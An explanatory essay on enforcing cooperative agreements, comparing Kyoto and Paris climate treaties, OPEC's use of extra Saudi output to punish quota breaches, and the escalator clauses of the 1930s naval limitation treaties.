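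In the three-country example, Kyoto's rule would make A owe 13.9 units in the second round, while the other two still owed 10 each. Heitzig and colleagues object that the total of 33.9 is higher than the efficient amount, so all three countries would have reason to agree on something lower. They also object that a country that never meets its obligations can carry its debt forward indefinitely, because the others do not react. They suggest that Kyoto could have used linear compensation instead, by reducing the obligations of the countries that complied.

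The rule also had a simpler weakness. It applied only to members, and any member could leave on a year's notice, including one facing the penalty. Barrett had already criticised the negotiators, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, for concentrating on targets and timetables and neglecting enforcement and participation.

Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but in 2010 they were about 17% above it. At that rate, each year of the period would have added a debt of about 30% of Canada's 1990 emissions, including the 30% addition. Canada announced its withdrawal in December 2011, and it took effect a year later, about two weeks before the period ended. The government put the cost of buying enough permits to comply at about 14 billion Canadian dollars. According to *Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties*,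 it also argued that the protocol was not doing much for the climate.

In Doha in December 2012, the remaining members adopted targets for 2013 to 2020 that averaged 19.5% below 1990 levels, compared with 3.3% in the first period. But the European Union, which supplied most of the participants, had already written its 20% target into law in 2009, so that target was not a response to Canada's exit. Meanwhile the treaty shrank. Japan and Russia had said in 2010 that they would accept no second target, so Canada's exit did not cause their decisions. Based on the emission shares in *Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties*, countries with Kyoto targets produced about 27% of the world's emissions in 2005, while those with Doha targets produced about 13% in 2012.

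The second round of targets became legally binding only on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered. Even if Canada had stayed, its penalty would have come out of an allowance that had no legal force until then. No other member punished Canada for leaving.

Karp and Sakamoto take Canada's exit as evidence that countries treat every agreement as provisional. In their model, members keep a good treaty because reopening it might produce a worse one, so no punishment is needed. This works only if members are neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic about the next negotiation. Members who expected another good treaty soon would leave the present one, hoping to free-ride on its successor, while members who expected nothing better would keep a mediocre one.

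### Forest credits after the American rejection of Kyoto

Kyoto's members had faced a bigger loss ten years before Canada left. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and in March 2001 President George W. Bush rejected it. This was a refusal to join rather than a breach of the treaty, but it changed the bargaining power of the remaining countries. The protocol could take effect only if the countries ratifying it included industrialised states responsible for at least 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The United States accounted for about 36%, which left 64%. Russia, with 17%, could now block the treaty alone, and Japan, with 8.5%, could block it together with almost any other sizeable emitter.

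The remaining countries kept these states in by allowing them to count more of the carbon that their managed forests absorb. In Bonn in July 2001, they capped these credits at 13 million tonnes of carbon a year for Japan, 12 million for Canada and 17.6 million for Russia. Japan's allowance equalled nearly 4% of its 1990 emissions, while its whole target was a 6% cut. In Marrakesh that November, they raised Russia's limit to 33 million tonnes.

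Some of the forest credits would probably have been granted even without the American rejection. The 1997 text already provided for them, and a conference in The Hague had broken down in November 2000 largely over how many to allow. The United States was still negotiating then and, like Japan and Canada, wanted generous terms. The clearest effect of the rejection is the increase in Russia's limit on these credits between July and November 2001, when the treaty could no longer take effect without Russia. The limit rose by 15.4 million tonnes of carbon a year, or about 56 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

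The concessions loosened the limits on the remaining members, as the farsighted rule would, but their purpose was to keep those members in. There is no sign that anyone meant to hurt the United States, and the credits probably did not. Russia's emissions had collapsed with its economy after 1990 and were already far below its target, so more credits gave it more to sell without requiring or causing much change in its emissions.

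How much any punishment could have achieved depends on why the United States stayed out of Kyoto. BloombergQuint's *All Politics Is Local, Including Climate Politics* reports that the political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger think fear of other countries' free-riding explains less of climate diplomacy than theorists suppose. In their account, domestic winners and losers fight over climate policy, and the oil industry lobbied hard against Kyoto. Before the treaty was signed, the Senate objected that it would not bind developing countries as it would rich ones, which sounds like a worry about free-riding. But if the industry's opposition was decisive, a threat by other countries to raise their emissions would have had little effect, since oil companies would not have borne the damage.

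### Pledges after the two American exits from Paris

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own pledge and is asked to submit a new or updated one every five years. The United States has left the agreement twice. President Trump announced the first exit in June 2017, and it took effect in November 2020. The United States rejoined in February 2021. Trump ordered the second exit in January 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

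The table gives the pledges of three large emitters over this time.

| Party | First pledge for 2030 | Revised pledge for 2030 | Pledge for 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | At least 40% below 1990 | At least 55% below 1990 (December 2020) | 66.25% to 72.5% below 1990 (November 2025) |
| China | Carbon dioxide per unit of economic output 60–65% below 2005 | More than 65% below 2005 (December 2020) | Greenhouse gases 7–10% below their peak (September 2025) |
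| Japan | 26% below 2013 | 46% below 2013 (April 2021) | 60% below 2013 (February 2025) |

None of the three loosened its pledge in response to an American exit. All promised more restraint, which in the four-party example would only have raised the leaver's payoff. But the dates of these pledges follow the treaty's timetable, which called for pledges in 2020 and 2025 whether or not the United States was a member. The European increase was part of a programme the European Commission had announced in December 2019. Japan raised its pledge for 2030 at a summit that President Biden hosted after the United States had returned, so the increase may have been a response to the return but can hardly have been one to the exit.

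Isolating a response requires knowing what the others would have pledged if the United States had stayed. *Does the World Free Ride on US Pledges* proposes a related measure, the ratio of the cuts pledged by the rest of the world to those pledged by the United States. It measures each cut against a forecast of emissions made at the time of the pledge, which excludes reductions that forecasters already expected. A high ratio would show that other countries are promising large cuts relative to those of the United States, but not that American promises are the reason, since a country may raise its pledge for reasons of its own. Pledging is also easier than cutting emissions, because a country can announce a higher pledge without changing what it does.

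### Punishing everyone or only the violator

*Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties* argues that these treaties are weak because retaliation by members harms everyone, not only the violator. It is part of political scientist Samuel Houskeeper's 2024 Columbia University dissertation, *Three Essays on the International Politics of Climate Change*. In this kind of retaliation, which Houskeeper calls collective reciprocity, members answer a defection by cutting back their own cooperation. Under club reciprocity, they withhold a club good from the violator alone. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, offers help with civilian nuclear power that members can deny to others.

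Grim, Penance-*m* and the farsighted rule all use collective reciprocity. Linear compensation comes closer to punishing the violator alone, but only while the violator agrees to provide the compensation. Kyoto's tradable permits were something like a club benefit, but Houskeeper judges the scheme badly designed and unenforceable.

Houskeeper argues that collective reciprocity works best in small groups, where each member knows that its own exit could bring the treaty down. China produces about a quarter of the world's emissions and the United States about half as much, but no other country produces even a tenth. An effective climate treaty therefore needs many members, and most of them can defect without causing it to collapse. A treaty with few members or weak targets does not solve this problem, because members see little reason to comply if the treaty would fail to protect the climate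 even with full compliance.

To test the argument, Houskeeper estimates whether treaties changed emissions at all. Richer and more democratic countries were both more likely to accept targets and more likely to cut emissions anyway, so simply comparing members with non-members would mislead. The study therefore uses a synthetic control, an artificial comparison group whose past emissions followed the same path as those of the participants. Houskeeper fits a statistical model to countries without targets and uses it to project what the participants would have emitted without the treaty. The study treats the gap between projected and actual emissions as the treaty's effect. The estimates below also account for income per head and democracy.

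| Treaty | Countries treated as bound | Years | Estimated effect, as a share of 1990 emissions | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto Protocol | 34 | 2005–2012 | +0.9% | 8.7 |
| Paris Agreement | 40 | 2016–2022 | −1.4% | 3.5 |
| Kigali Amendment (HFCs only) | 40 | 2019–2022 | −11.7% | 3.3 |

Kyoto appears to have cut emissions by 25%, but the effect disappears after adjusting for income and democracy. The Paris estimate is close to zero with or without the adjustment. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), a group of powerful greenhouse gases used in cooling, to the Montreal Protocol. It is the only one of the three with a statistically significant effect. Houskeeper attributes this to club reciprocity, because the Montreal system's trade restrictions can also apply to members that break the rules, and members that comply can receive financial help.

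The results for Kyoto and Paris are weaker evidence of failure than they seem. The Kyoto estimate has a standard error of 8.7 points, so it is compatible with anything from a cut of about 16% to an increase of about 18%. The average Kyoto target was a cut of 3.3%, so the method could not have detected full compliance with it. The Paris estimate is more precise but rules out only cuts larger than about 8%, seven years into an agreement whose main targets were for 2030. Nearly every country joined Paris, so Houskeeper had to compare members that made strict pledges with members that made loose ones. This comparison would miss any effect the agreement had on both groups alike.

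The Kigali result also does not show that the threat of trade restrictions caused the cut in emissions. The amendment's ban on trading HFCs with non-members does not begin until 2033, so during the years studied it could have worked only through anticipation. The European Union had been phasing down HFCs under its own law since 2015. HFCs are also easier for industry to replace than fossil fuels. Finally, many countries used few HFCs in 1990, so a cut of 12% of the 1990 level is a smaller share of their current emissions.

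Club reciprocity also has to be credible. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) argues that a climate treaty must enforce both participation and compliance, and considers trade restrictions as a way to do so, but cautions that restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy. An importing country that blocks trade with a violator bears some of the economic loss itself.

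## How OPEC members punish quota breaches by producing more

Oil exporters have used the kind of punishment that economists have mostly modelled for climate treaties. The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) has set output quotas for its members since 1982. When other members have exceeded their quotas, Saudi Arabia, the largest producer in OPEC, has at times responded by pumping more oil. This hurts the violators because they sell in the same market, where the extra Saudi oil lowers the price.

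Kemp and Van Doren (2023), in *Misperceptions of OPEC Capability and Behavior*, describe OPEC as more a political club than an effective cartel, partly because members cheat and nobody enforces the quotas. Saudi Arabia's production increases are the main evidence against their claim about enforcement.

### The gain from exceeding a quota

Buyers cannot quickly reduce their use of oil, so a small cut in supply raises the price sharply, and exporters as a group earn more from fewer barrels. Each member would earn still more by exceeding its quota while the others kept to theirs, because it would receive all the revenue from its extra barrels but bear only part of the loss from the lower price.

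Suppose two equal producers, A and B, pump oil at no cost, and the price in dollars is 120 minus their combined output. The table shows what each earns per round.

| Situation | A's output | B's output | Price | A's revenue | B's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep to a quota of 30 | 30 | 30 | 60 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| A exceeds its quota | 45 | 30 | 45 | 2,025 | 1,350 |
| Ordinary competition | 40 | 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
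| Both flood the market | 50 | 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| B floods the market, A holds back | 35 | 50 | 35 | 1,225 | 1,750 |

In ordinary competition, which economists call the Cournot outcome, each producer chooses the output that earns it the most, given what the other produces. The quota raises each producer's revenue from 1,600 to 1,800, but A can get 2,025 by breaching it. If B still kept to its quota, it would get 1,350, less than the 1,600 it would earn with no cartel.

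### The stick and the carrot

The simplest threat is Grim, which here means a permanent return to ordinary competition. If A cheated, it would gain 225 in that round and lose 200 in every later round. This deters A only if it values each round at least 53% as much as the one before. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*, a lecture chapter on cartels, shows that this minimum rises toward 100% as the number of producers grows. Its formula gives 78% for twelve equal producers.

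The economist Dilip Abreu found a stronger threat in the 1980s. For one period after a breach, all producers pump more than they would in ordinary competition (the stick), and then they return to the quota (the carrot). If any producer doesn't do its part in the punishment, the punishment starts again. According to the passages quoted in *A note on Abreu (1986)* (2005), Abreu proved that the best version of this scheme is more severe than a return to ordinary competition.

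In the example, the stick is the round in which both producers pump 50. A producer that cheats gains 225 but loses 800 in the next round, when it gets 1,000 instead of 1,800. It has no reason to cheat if it values the next round at least 28% as much as the present one. One harsh round deters producers who are too impatient to be deterred by the threat of permanent competition.

The promised return to the quota makes the harsh round credible. Once that round begins, A could earn 1,225 instead of 1,000 by cutting its output to 35. But it would then face another round at 1,000 before getting back to 1,800, so it would again gain 225 and lose 800. Without the promised return, A would have nothing to lose by cutting its output. Like Grim, though, the scheme is not renegotiation-proof, since both producers would do better to skip the punishment.

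The punishment can also last longer and be milder in each period. MIT OpenCourseWare describes price wars of several rounds in which, if any member shirks, everyone starts again from the first round. The first round is the hardest to enforce because the reward for carrying out the punishment is then furthest away. In the chapter's model, the best long price war supports the same cartel output as the best one-round price war.

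### Three increases in output

Real punishments in the oil market have been less tidy. The table compares three episodes. Prices for the two later ones are monthly averages for Brent, the international benchmark. Revenue for those two is the Brent price times Saudi output (2020) or the Saudi target (2025).

| | 1985–86 | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in output, barrels a day | Saudi Arabia from 2.5 million to 4.7 million | Saudi Arabia from 9.7 million to about 11.6 million | Eight countries' targets up by about 2.6 million |
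| Price per barrel | From about $28 to $12 | From $56 to $18 | From $73 to $63 |
| Duration | Nine months | Five weeks until a deal | Nine monthly increases |
| Saudi revenue | Slightly lower | About 60% lower, during the pandemic | About 3% lower |
| Compliance afterward | New limits, then more cheating | Deep cuts, mostly carried out | Overproducers still owed cuts at the end of the year |

### Saudi Arabia stops making room for the others

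Until 1985, Saudi Arabia defended the official oil price by cutting its own output when other members exceeded their quotas. Griffin (1992), in *OPEC and World Oil Prices*, therefore calls it the "swing producer" of those years. OPEC's total stayed mostly within its limit only because of these cuts. Saudi output fell from about 10 million barrels a day in 1980 to 2.2 million in August 1985, or 15% of OPEC's production, although the Saudi quota was 27%.

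The Saudis were over-providing restraint, which rewarded defection, as in the four-party example. Other members could cheat at almost no cost to themselves, because the Saudis withdrew a barrel for each extra barrel that reached the market.

In late 1985, Saudi Arabia began discounting its oil as much as necessary to sell its full quota. Its "netback" contracts tied the price of crude to what refiners earned from the products. By the following July, the price had fallen by more than half. *Lessons from the 1986 Oil Price Collapse* (Gately, 1986) found that revenue for OPEC as a whole fell sharply, but Saudi revenue declined only slightly because the extra volume almost offset the lower price.

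The difference came from idle capacity. The Saudis had been producing about a quarter of what they produced in 1980, so they could nearly double their sales. Most other members had cut much less and had less room to expand. In Gately's simulations, Saudi Arabia and its Gulf neighbours earned about the same in 1986 at $18 a barrel as at $26, and almost 20% less at $10. The other members earned less at each lower price.

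It is less clear how much of the price collapse was due to the punishment. In the discussion printed with Gately's paper, the economist Robert Pindyck doubted that the increase in Gulf output could explain a fall from $28 to $14. He thought $23 was a better starting point, because traders in December 1985 were already selling oil at that price for delivery six months later.

In August 1986, OPEC agreed on new limits that required nearly every member to cut production, as Saudi Arabia had wanted. But Griffin reports that members continued to exceed their quotas, and that Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) apparently disregarded theirs in the late 1980s. The average oil price, in 1990 dollars, was $30.56 in 1985 and did not rise above $20.39 in any of the next five years.

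### Punishment or market share

Gately attributes the increase to Saudi Arabia and some of its neighbours deciding to take a larger share of the market. On this view, they acted in their own interest, and the harm to members that exceeded their quotas was a side effect, though a useful one because it made later Saudi threats more believable.

Griffin and Neilson (1994), in *The 1985-86 Oil Price Collapse and Afterwards*, combine the two explanations. They find that Saudi Arabia gave up the role of swing producer when its profits fell below what it could expect from ordinary competition, and then drove the price down to the competitive level. In the example, B is in the same position when it keeps its quota while A cheats, because B then earns 1,350 instead of the 1,600 it could expect from ordinary competition. After the collapse, the Saudis appear to have followed a tit-for-tat strategy,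 punishing excessive cheating by raising their own output.

If Griffin and Neilson are right, the best-known case of punishment by extra production involved little or no over-provision. Saudi Arabia threatened to stop subsidising the other members and compete with them instead. The threat was credible because Saudi Arabia preferred to do this anyway. It did not use Abreu's stick, which requires producers to produce more than they would under ordinary competition.

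The last months of the price war may be an exception. Gately calculated that the Gulf producers could have raised their 1986 revenue by cutting output on their own until the price rose from $12 to between $16 and $20. By that measure, they were over-providing output by July. Griffin disagreed in a published comment, calling the Saudi move a "no-lose gambit". If it restored discipline, the price would recover and the Saudis could sell more than before. If it failed, cheap oil would increase demand, and countries with vast low-cost reserves would profit most. Whether $12 was a sacrifice therefore depends on how many years ahead the Saudi government was looking.

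It is hard to tell from output figures whether a producer is punishing others or defending its market share, because matching their excess barrel for barrel does both. Once the others comply, a punisher should cut back, while a producer seeking market share should not. The Saudis did agree to limits in August 1986, but with oil at $12 a barrel, either motive gave them a reason to.

Later data give little support to the idea that Saudi Arabia regularly punished overproduction. Dibooglu and AlGudhea's *All Time Cheaters Versus Cheaters in Distress* compared monthly output with quotas from January 1986 to March 2004. OPEC members exceeded their quotas by 3.4% on average, and the UAE by 17.6%. The study found no statistically significant link between Saudi overproduction and overproduction by other members. The Saudis overproduced in response only when the study's model simulated an unusually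 large breach. That fits Griffin and Neilson's claim that the Saudis punished excessive cheating, but a simulated response to a rare event is weak evidence of what they would do.

It makes sense to tolerate small breaches, since flooding the market over one would cost more than it recovered, but this leaves small producers with a reason to cheat. In *OPEC Production*, Griffin and Vielhaber (1994) simulated a Saudi tit-for-tat strategy. It greatly reduced the gain from cheating, but smaller producers still came out ahead. Griffin adds that a member can weaken the threat of retaliation by convincing the others that it won't back down. If it announces that its quota is unjust and that it will pump 500,000 barrels a day more whatever happens, the others only hurt themselves by retaliating. The incentive to cheat would disappear if all members matched any excess in proportion, but Griffin found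 little cohesion even among the Gulf producers.

### The price war of March and April 2020

By 2020, OPEC was coordinating its output with Russia and other exporters in a larger group called OPEC+. On 6 March 2020, as the pandemic reduced demand for fuel, Russia refused to join a further production cut that Saudi Arabia wanted. Within two days, Saudi Arabia had slashed its prices, and it soon announced that it would raise output to a record level in April.

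Russia had declined to accept a tighter quota but had not breached one, and the existing limits were due to expire at the end of the month. Saudi Arabia was therefore using its extra oil to bargain over the next agreement, on the same principle as in 1986. Russia was already producing near capacity and could not make up for a lower price by selling much more.

At the end of March, Halff (2020), in *Saudi-Russia oil war is a game theory masterstroke*, defended the price war against analysts who called it collective suicide. Halff used a new model of how big low-cost producers such as Saudi Arabia can get the most revenue from their oil. This again explains the price war by self-interest, with punishing Russia at most a bonus. But the cost to Saudi Arabia was much higher than in 1986. Saudi Arabia had been producing 9.7 million barrels a day and could raise output by only about a fifth, while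 the price fell by two thirds.

On 12 April, the OPEC+ countries agreed to cut 9.7 million barrels a day from May, their largest coordinated cut yet. Saudi Arabia and Russia each accepted a ceiling of 8.5 million. By the group's own count, its members carried out 87% of the promised cuts in May and 107% in June, when Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and the UAE cut more than they had promised. Members that had fallen short had to make additional cuts later, much as under Kyoto's penalty rule.

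The stick-and-carrot sequence is clearer here than in any other episode, but the price war was probably not the main cause of the deal. World demand fell by roughly a fifth that April, storage tanks were filling, and the US president was pressing both governments to settle. Exporters would have had to cut deeply even if the Saudis had never raised output.

### The increases of 2025

From April to December 2025, eight OPEC+ countries raised their production targets every month. Argus Media reports that they fully reversed one set of cuts, worth 2.2 million barrels a day, and began to reverse another. Press reports that spring, citing officials in the group, described the increases as Saudi pressure on Kazakhstan and Iraq, which had been exceeding their quotas. The group attributed the increases to healthy demand and low stocks. Oil & Gas Journal's *OPEC+ to pause oil production hikes for first-quarter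 2026* describes the policy as a strategy to regain market share.

The punishment was mild. The price fell by about $10 a barrel over the nine months, and some of that fall followed the tariffs the United States announced in April. Saudi Arabia lost little because it received the largest increase in volume. The overproducers also got higher targets, which turned part of their excess into permitted output.

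Compliance did not fully recover. At the end of November, the eight countries were still promising to compensate for overproduction going back to January 2024, according to Okaz (2025). Rigzone's *OPEC Receives Updated Compensation Plans* (2025) reports that they had just submitted revised schedules for doing so. Kazakhstan's government said it could not order cuts by the foreign companies that run its largest fields and had recently expanded the biggest. If so, a lower price could not make it enforce its quota.

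### OPEC after the UAE's exit

OPEC began 2026 with twelve members and lost one of the largest on 1 May, when the UAE left OPEC and OPEC+ after 59 years. Its departure could cut OPEC's share of world crude output from 35% to 31%, according to US government data cited in Times of Oman's *Opec's global crude output share could fall from 35% to 31%* (2026).

Seven OPEC+ countries now coordinate voluntary changes in output: Saudi Arabia, Russia, Iraq, Kuwait, Kazakhstan, Algeria and Oman. At the start of the year, their targets ranged from 10.1 million barrels a day for Saudi Arabia to 811,000 for Oman (Enerdata, *OPEC+ will pause oil production increments in the first quarter of 2026*, 2025). They last agreed to an increase in August and have kept their targets unchanged since September. ABC News' *Major OPEC+ members end meeting without disclosing 2027 production targets* (2026) reports that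 they announced no figures for 2027 when they met on 29 November, and that Iraq is negotiating for a higher ceiling. The 2027 ceilings are to depend on an assessment of how much each country can sustainably produce (Interfax, 2025).

The UAE openly left OPEC and has gained from higher sales. MarineLink's *UAE Oil Exports Rise Since Leaving OPEC* (2026) reports that in September the country pumped 470,000 barrels a day more than its quota would have allowed in May, though the UAE's state oil company disputes the data. Analysts disagree about how much the exit contributed to the higher sales, because the UAE also took more risks than its neighbours to resume exports during the war between the United States, Israel and Iran.

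The remaining members have not punished the UAE by flooding the market, and most of those in the Gulf could not do so now. The war has disrupted their shipments for months, and MEED's *Opec+ keeps December oil output targets steady* (2026) reports that most of them are pumping well below their targets. Brent was at about $91 a barrel in late November, so the UAE is selling its additional oil at a high price. The threat of extra output works only if a large producer has idle capacity and a way to get the oil to buyers.

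### Why the punishment could end

Because oil prices are public, producers learn within days whether the market is flooded, but they take longer to learn who flooded it. MIT OpenCourseWare's model assumes that all firms see each other's past output, but the economist Morris Adelman, commenting on Gately's paper, noted that OPEC members often falsified their production figures. Independent estimates have not solved the problem. For the UAE's output in September 2026, MarineLink gives 3.9 million barrels a day from OPEC's sources and 4.4 million from the International Energy Agency. That difference of 0.5 million barrels a day is as large as the UAE's excess over its quota according to OPEC's figure.

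Abreu's scheme can work with less information than this, because all producers raise output together and nobody has to identify the cheater. But weak demand can also lower the price, so producers that reacted to the price alone would sometimes start a price war when no one had cheated.

The punishment can end because producers can cut output again, as they did in August 1986 and May 2020. In early 2026, the eight OPEC+ countries said they would retain "full flexibility" to pause or reverse their output changes, OGN reports. A violator can therefore expect a higher price soon after it complies, and the punishers can expect to recover part of what they lost. Abreu's carrot depends on this recovery, and it would be much harder to offer under a training cap because models trained during the punishment would still exist after it ended.

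Even with oil, recovery takes time. Much of the oil that exporters pumped in spring 2020 went into storage, and stocks took about a year of restrained production to return to normal.

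## The naval treaties that let members build more if a rival did

Saudi Arabia improvised its price wars, but the naval powers of the 1930s set out in their treaties how they could respond if a rival built more. Two of their agreements contained escalator clauses, which let members exceed the limits on warships if another country's building threatened their security. Everyone knew in advance that the limits could rise, as under the farsighted rule, but each member decided for itself how much to build.

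### The limits and Japan's departure

The first treaty, which five powers signed at Washington in February 1922, capped the total tonnage of each navy's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The text in ibiblio's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) allows 525,000 tons each to the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 to Japan, and 175,000 each to France and Italy. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. Tonnages are in standard displacement, the weight of a ship ready for sea but without fuel.

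The same powers signed a second treaty in London in 1930. It added limits on the total tonnage of smaller warships, though only the United States, Britain and Japan accepted them. Japan could have 105,500 tons of destroyers, for example, while the other two could have 150,000 tons each.

The Washington treaty had no escalator clause. A member whose circumstances changed could ask for a conference, and a member at war could suspend most of its obligations. Any member could also end the treaty for all five by giving two years' notice, which is much like the threat of collapse that Chander and Tulkens proposed for climate treaties.

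The prospect of collapse can deter only a member that prefers the treaty to having none, and it did not deter Japan, which gave notice in December 1934. *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* explains that Japan wanted to abolish the system of ratios, under which it was allowed three tons of capital ships for every five allowed to the United States or Britain. Japan had asked the other members to give notice jointly, but none agreed.

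Both treaties' tonnage limits lapsed at the end of 1936. By then, Britain, the United States and France had signed a replacement without Japan, which had walked out of the talks. Its text, in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, limits battleships to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns, aircraft carriers to 23,000 tons and submarines to 2,000 tons, but does not limit the total tonnage of a fleet. Members also had to announce their building programmes each year and share the details of a ship four months before starting work on it. The treaty was to run until the end of 1942. Germany and the Soviet Union accepted similar limits in separate agreements with Britain.

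### Who could exceed the limits, and when

The table compares the main escalator provisions.

| Provision | Trigger | Evidence | Notice | What the other members could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1930, Article 21 | New ships of a country outside the tonnage limits affect a member's security | The member's own opinion, with reasons | Notification, but no waiting period | Make a proportionate increase in the same type of ship |
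| 1936, Article 4 | A Washington signatory fails to accept 14-inch guns by 1 April 1937 | The missing agreement | None | Mount guns of up to 16 inches |
| 1936, Article 25 | A non-member authorises, builds or acquires a ship over the limits | No standard of proof; the member gives its reasons | Three months, with consultation | Exceed the limits for the rest of the treaty, unless they agree otherwise |
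| 1936, Article 26 | Another change of circumstances affects a member's security | The member's own opinion, with reasons | Three months, with consultation | Change that year's building programme, within the size limits |

According to the New Zealand Herald's *COMPETITIVE NAVAL POLICIES* (1936), Britain, the United States and Japan added Article 21 as an afterthought because a race between France and Italy in the Mediterranean would have endangered Britain. If one member used the article to build more, the others were allowed a "proportionate increase", according to the official print in Papers Past, New Zealand's digital archive. This protected the ratios between members. If Britain had added 10% to its destroyers because of French building, the United States and Japan could have added 10% too, although France threatened neither.

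Article 25 let each member exceed the limits by as much as it thought its security required, with no set proportion. The member had to state exactly how far it would go and why, and the members then had three months to negotiate smaller departures. After that, every member could exceed the limits, including those that had given no notice.

Article 25 applied only to ships of non-members. If a member secretly built an oversized battleship, the others could only invoke Article 26, which left the size limits in place. General treaty law might have released them from those limits, but the treaty itself prescribed no matching response.

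In 1936, the last year of the older treaty, its members interpreted Article 21 loosely. Britain had more destroyers than the treaty allowed and hoped to keep the extra ones through friendly negotiation. In *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham)*, US Secretary of State Cordell Hull preferred that Britain invoke the article, and reserved the American right to keep a proportionate excess. That December, Japan proposed to invoke it to keep old submarines. Japan cited the international situation and Britain's decision to invoke the article for four cruisers, but did not cite new construction by a country outside the limits. *Memorandum by Messrs. William T. Turner and Eugene H. Dooman* records the American answer that Japan was the sole judge of its own security. The treaty had only two weeks left, so the United States gave up little by agreeing.

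### From 14-inch to 16-inch guns

Japan knew that the maximum gun size would rise if it rejected the 14-inch limit. In January 1937, according to Hull in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*, Britain was about to tell Japan that the other leading naval powers had all accepted the limit, with an exception for two Soviet ships, and to ask it to do nothing that would make them invoke an escalator clause. Hansard (1937), the record of the British Parliament, reports that Japan refused the limit on 27 March. The maximum therefore rose to 16 inches.

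The change came too late for Britain. Matthew Wright, a historian writing for Navy General Board, explains that the Admiralty had to order the guns for its 1937 battleships by late 1936. It therefore built three more ships with 14-inch guns after the two it had already begun. The United States was on a later schedule and could still give its North Carolina class 16-inch guns.

### Japan's secret battleships

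Once Japan was outside the treaties, it no longer told the others what it was building. In December 1936, the American ambassador in Tokyo reported that naval attachés there thought 50,000-ton battleships were possible (Grew, 1936, *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*). The British had information that Japan was testing 18-inch guns. Article 25 required proof that Japan had ordered an oversized ship, and neither report provided it.

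On 5 February 1938, the three members asked Japan for explicit assurances that reports of it exceeding the limits were unfounded. Foreign Secretary Anthony Eden told Parliament that they would otherwise resume their liberty of action (Hansard, 1938). The British note set a deadline of 20 February, after which Britain would assume that Japan was building or had authorised ships over the limits (Manawatu Standard, *TEXT OF NOTES*, 1938). Japan therefore had to disprove the reports to keep the limits in place.

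Japan replied a week later without giving the information. Papers Past's *DETAILS REFUSED* summarises Japan's argument that secrecy was not evidence that it was building oversized ships, and that limiting the size of ships was unfair without also limiting their number. Japan added that it would have to alter its own plans if the others built more.

The members were not sure they had enough evidence against Japan to act. In March, Hull (1938) admitted in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)* that there was "no completely convincing evidence", and France could not confirm the reports either. Norman Davis, who had led the American delegation at the 1936 conference, therefore preferred Article 26. But Moffat noted in *Memorandum by the Chief of the Division of European Affairs (Moffat)* that only Article 25 would lift the size limits for the rest of the treaty.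 Britain and the United States invoked Article 25 at the end of March, arguing that Japan's silence forced them to believe the reports.

There had been one chance of a settlement. The American report *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State* says that the Japanese ambassador had privately asked which assurances would make escalation unnecessary. Britain wanted Japan to declare that it was building nothing over the limits and to disclose its maximum tonnages and gun calibres. In return, Japan could receive similar information, and nobody would publish the figures. British officials also suggested invoking the clause at once and continuing to talk during the three-month wait. But Japan could no longer truthfully make the declaration, because it had begun building the giant battleship *Yamato* in November 1937.

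### The new limit of 45,000 tons

The United States at first wanted no new limit. In *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, Hull ruled one out for the life of the treaty and warned that the United States might act alone if the talks dragged on. Britain hoped for a limit of about 40,000 tons, partly because its home dockyards could not take ships more than 110 feet wide. France feared that without a new limit, other European navies would start building larger ships.

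Kennedy reported in *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State* that British officials insisted at a meeting in April that even a high limit was better than none. The United States partly gave way in May, when Hull offered to accept a limit of 45,000 tons, but nothing lower, and to keep the 16-inch limit on guns. A few days later, Hull added that each power should have complete freedom if the others refused.

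Britain, France and the United States signed a protocol containing the American figures on 30 June 1938, three months after the first notice. Hansard records that Germany signed a similar protocol with Britain the same day. Britain announced it would build nothing over 40,000 tons for the time being. France had already said it would stay at 35,000 unless another European power went higher, according to Papers Past's *NAVY STRENGTH*.

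The table compares the limits with the ships.

| Limit or class of ship | Standard displacement (tons) | Largest guns (inches) |
|---|---|---|
| Limit from April 1937 | 35,000 | 16 |
| Limit from June 1938 | 45,000 | 16 |
| Planned British Lion class | About 40,550 | 16 |
| American Iowa class | About 45,000 | 16 |
| Japanese Yamato class | About 64,000 | 18.1 |

Wright puts the *Yamato* class above 69,000 tons, but that is closer to the ships' weight with fuel aboard. Their standard displacement is usually given as 62,000 to 65,000 tons. British and American officials had expected at least 43,000 tons. They were right that Japan had exceeded the old limit, but its ships also exceeded the new limit by about 40%.

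### A right to build, not a duty

No member had to build anything after Japan exceeded the limits. The United States chose battleships of 45,000 tons, Britain 40,000 and France 35,000. A rule that set the response in advance would have required all three to build larger battleships, whether or not it suited them. If it had required Britain to build 45,000-ton ships, Britain might have had to enlarge its docks first.

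Members could choose whether to build larger ships, so the threat to do so was credible only to the extent that they wanted such ships anyway. The US Navy was already considering faster and larger battleships in late 1937, before Japan refused to give assurances. Its first sketches were for ships of just over 49,000 tons. Japan's building may have strengthened the case for such ships, but there is little sign that any member over-provided armament to punish Japan. Saudi Arabia similarly followed its own interest in 1985, when it stopped limiting its oil output to make room for other producers.

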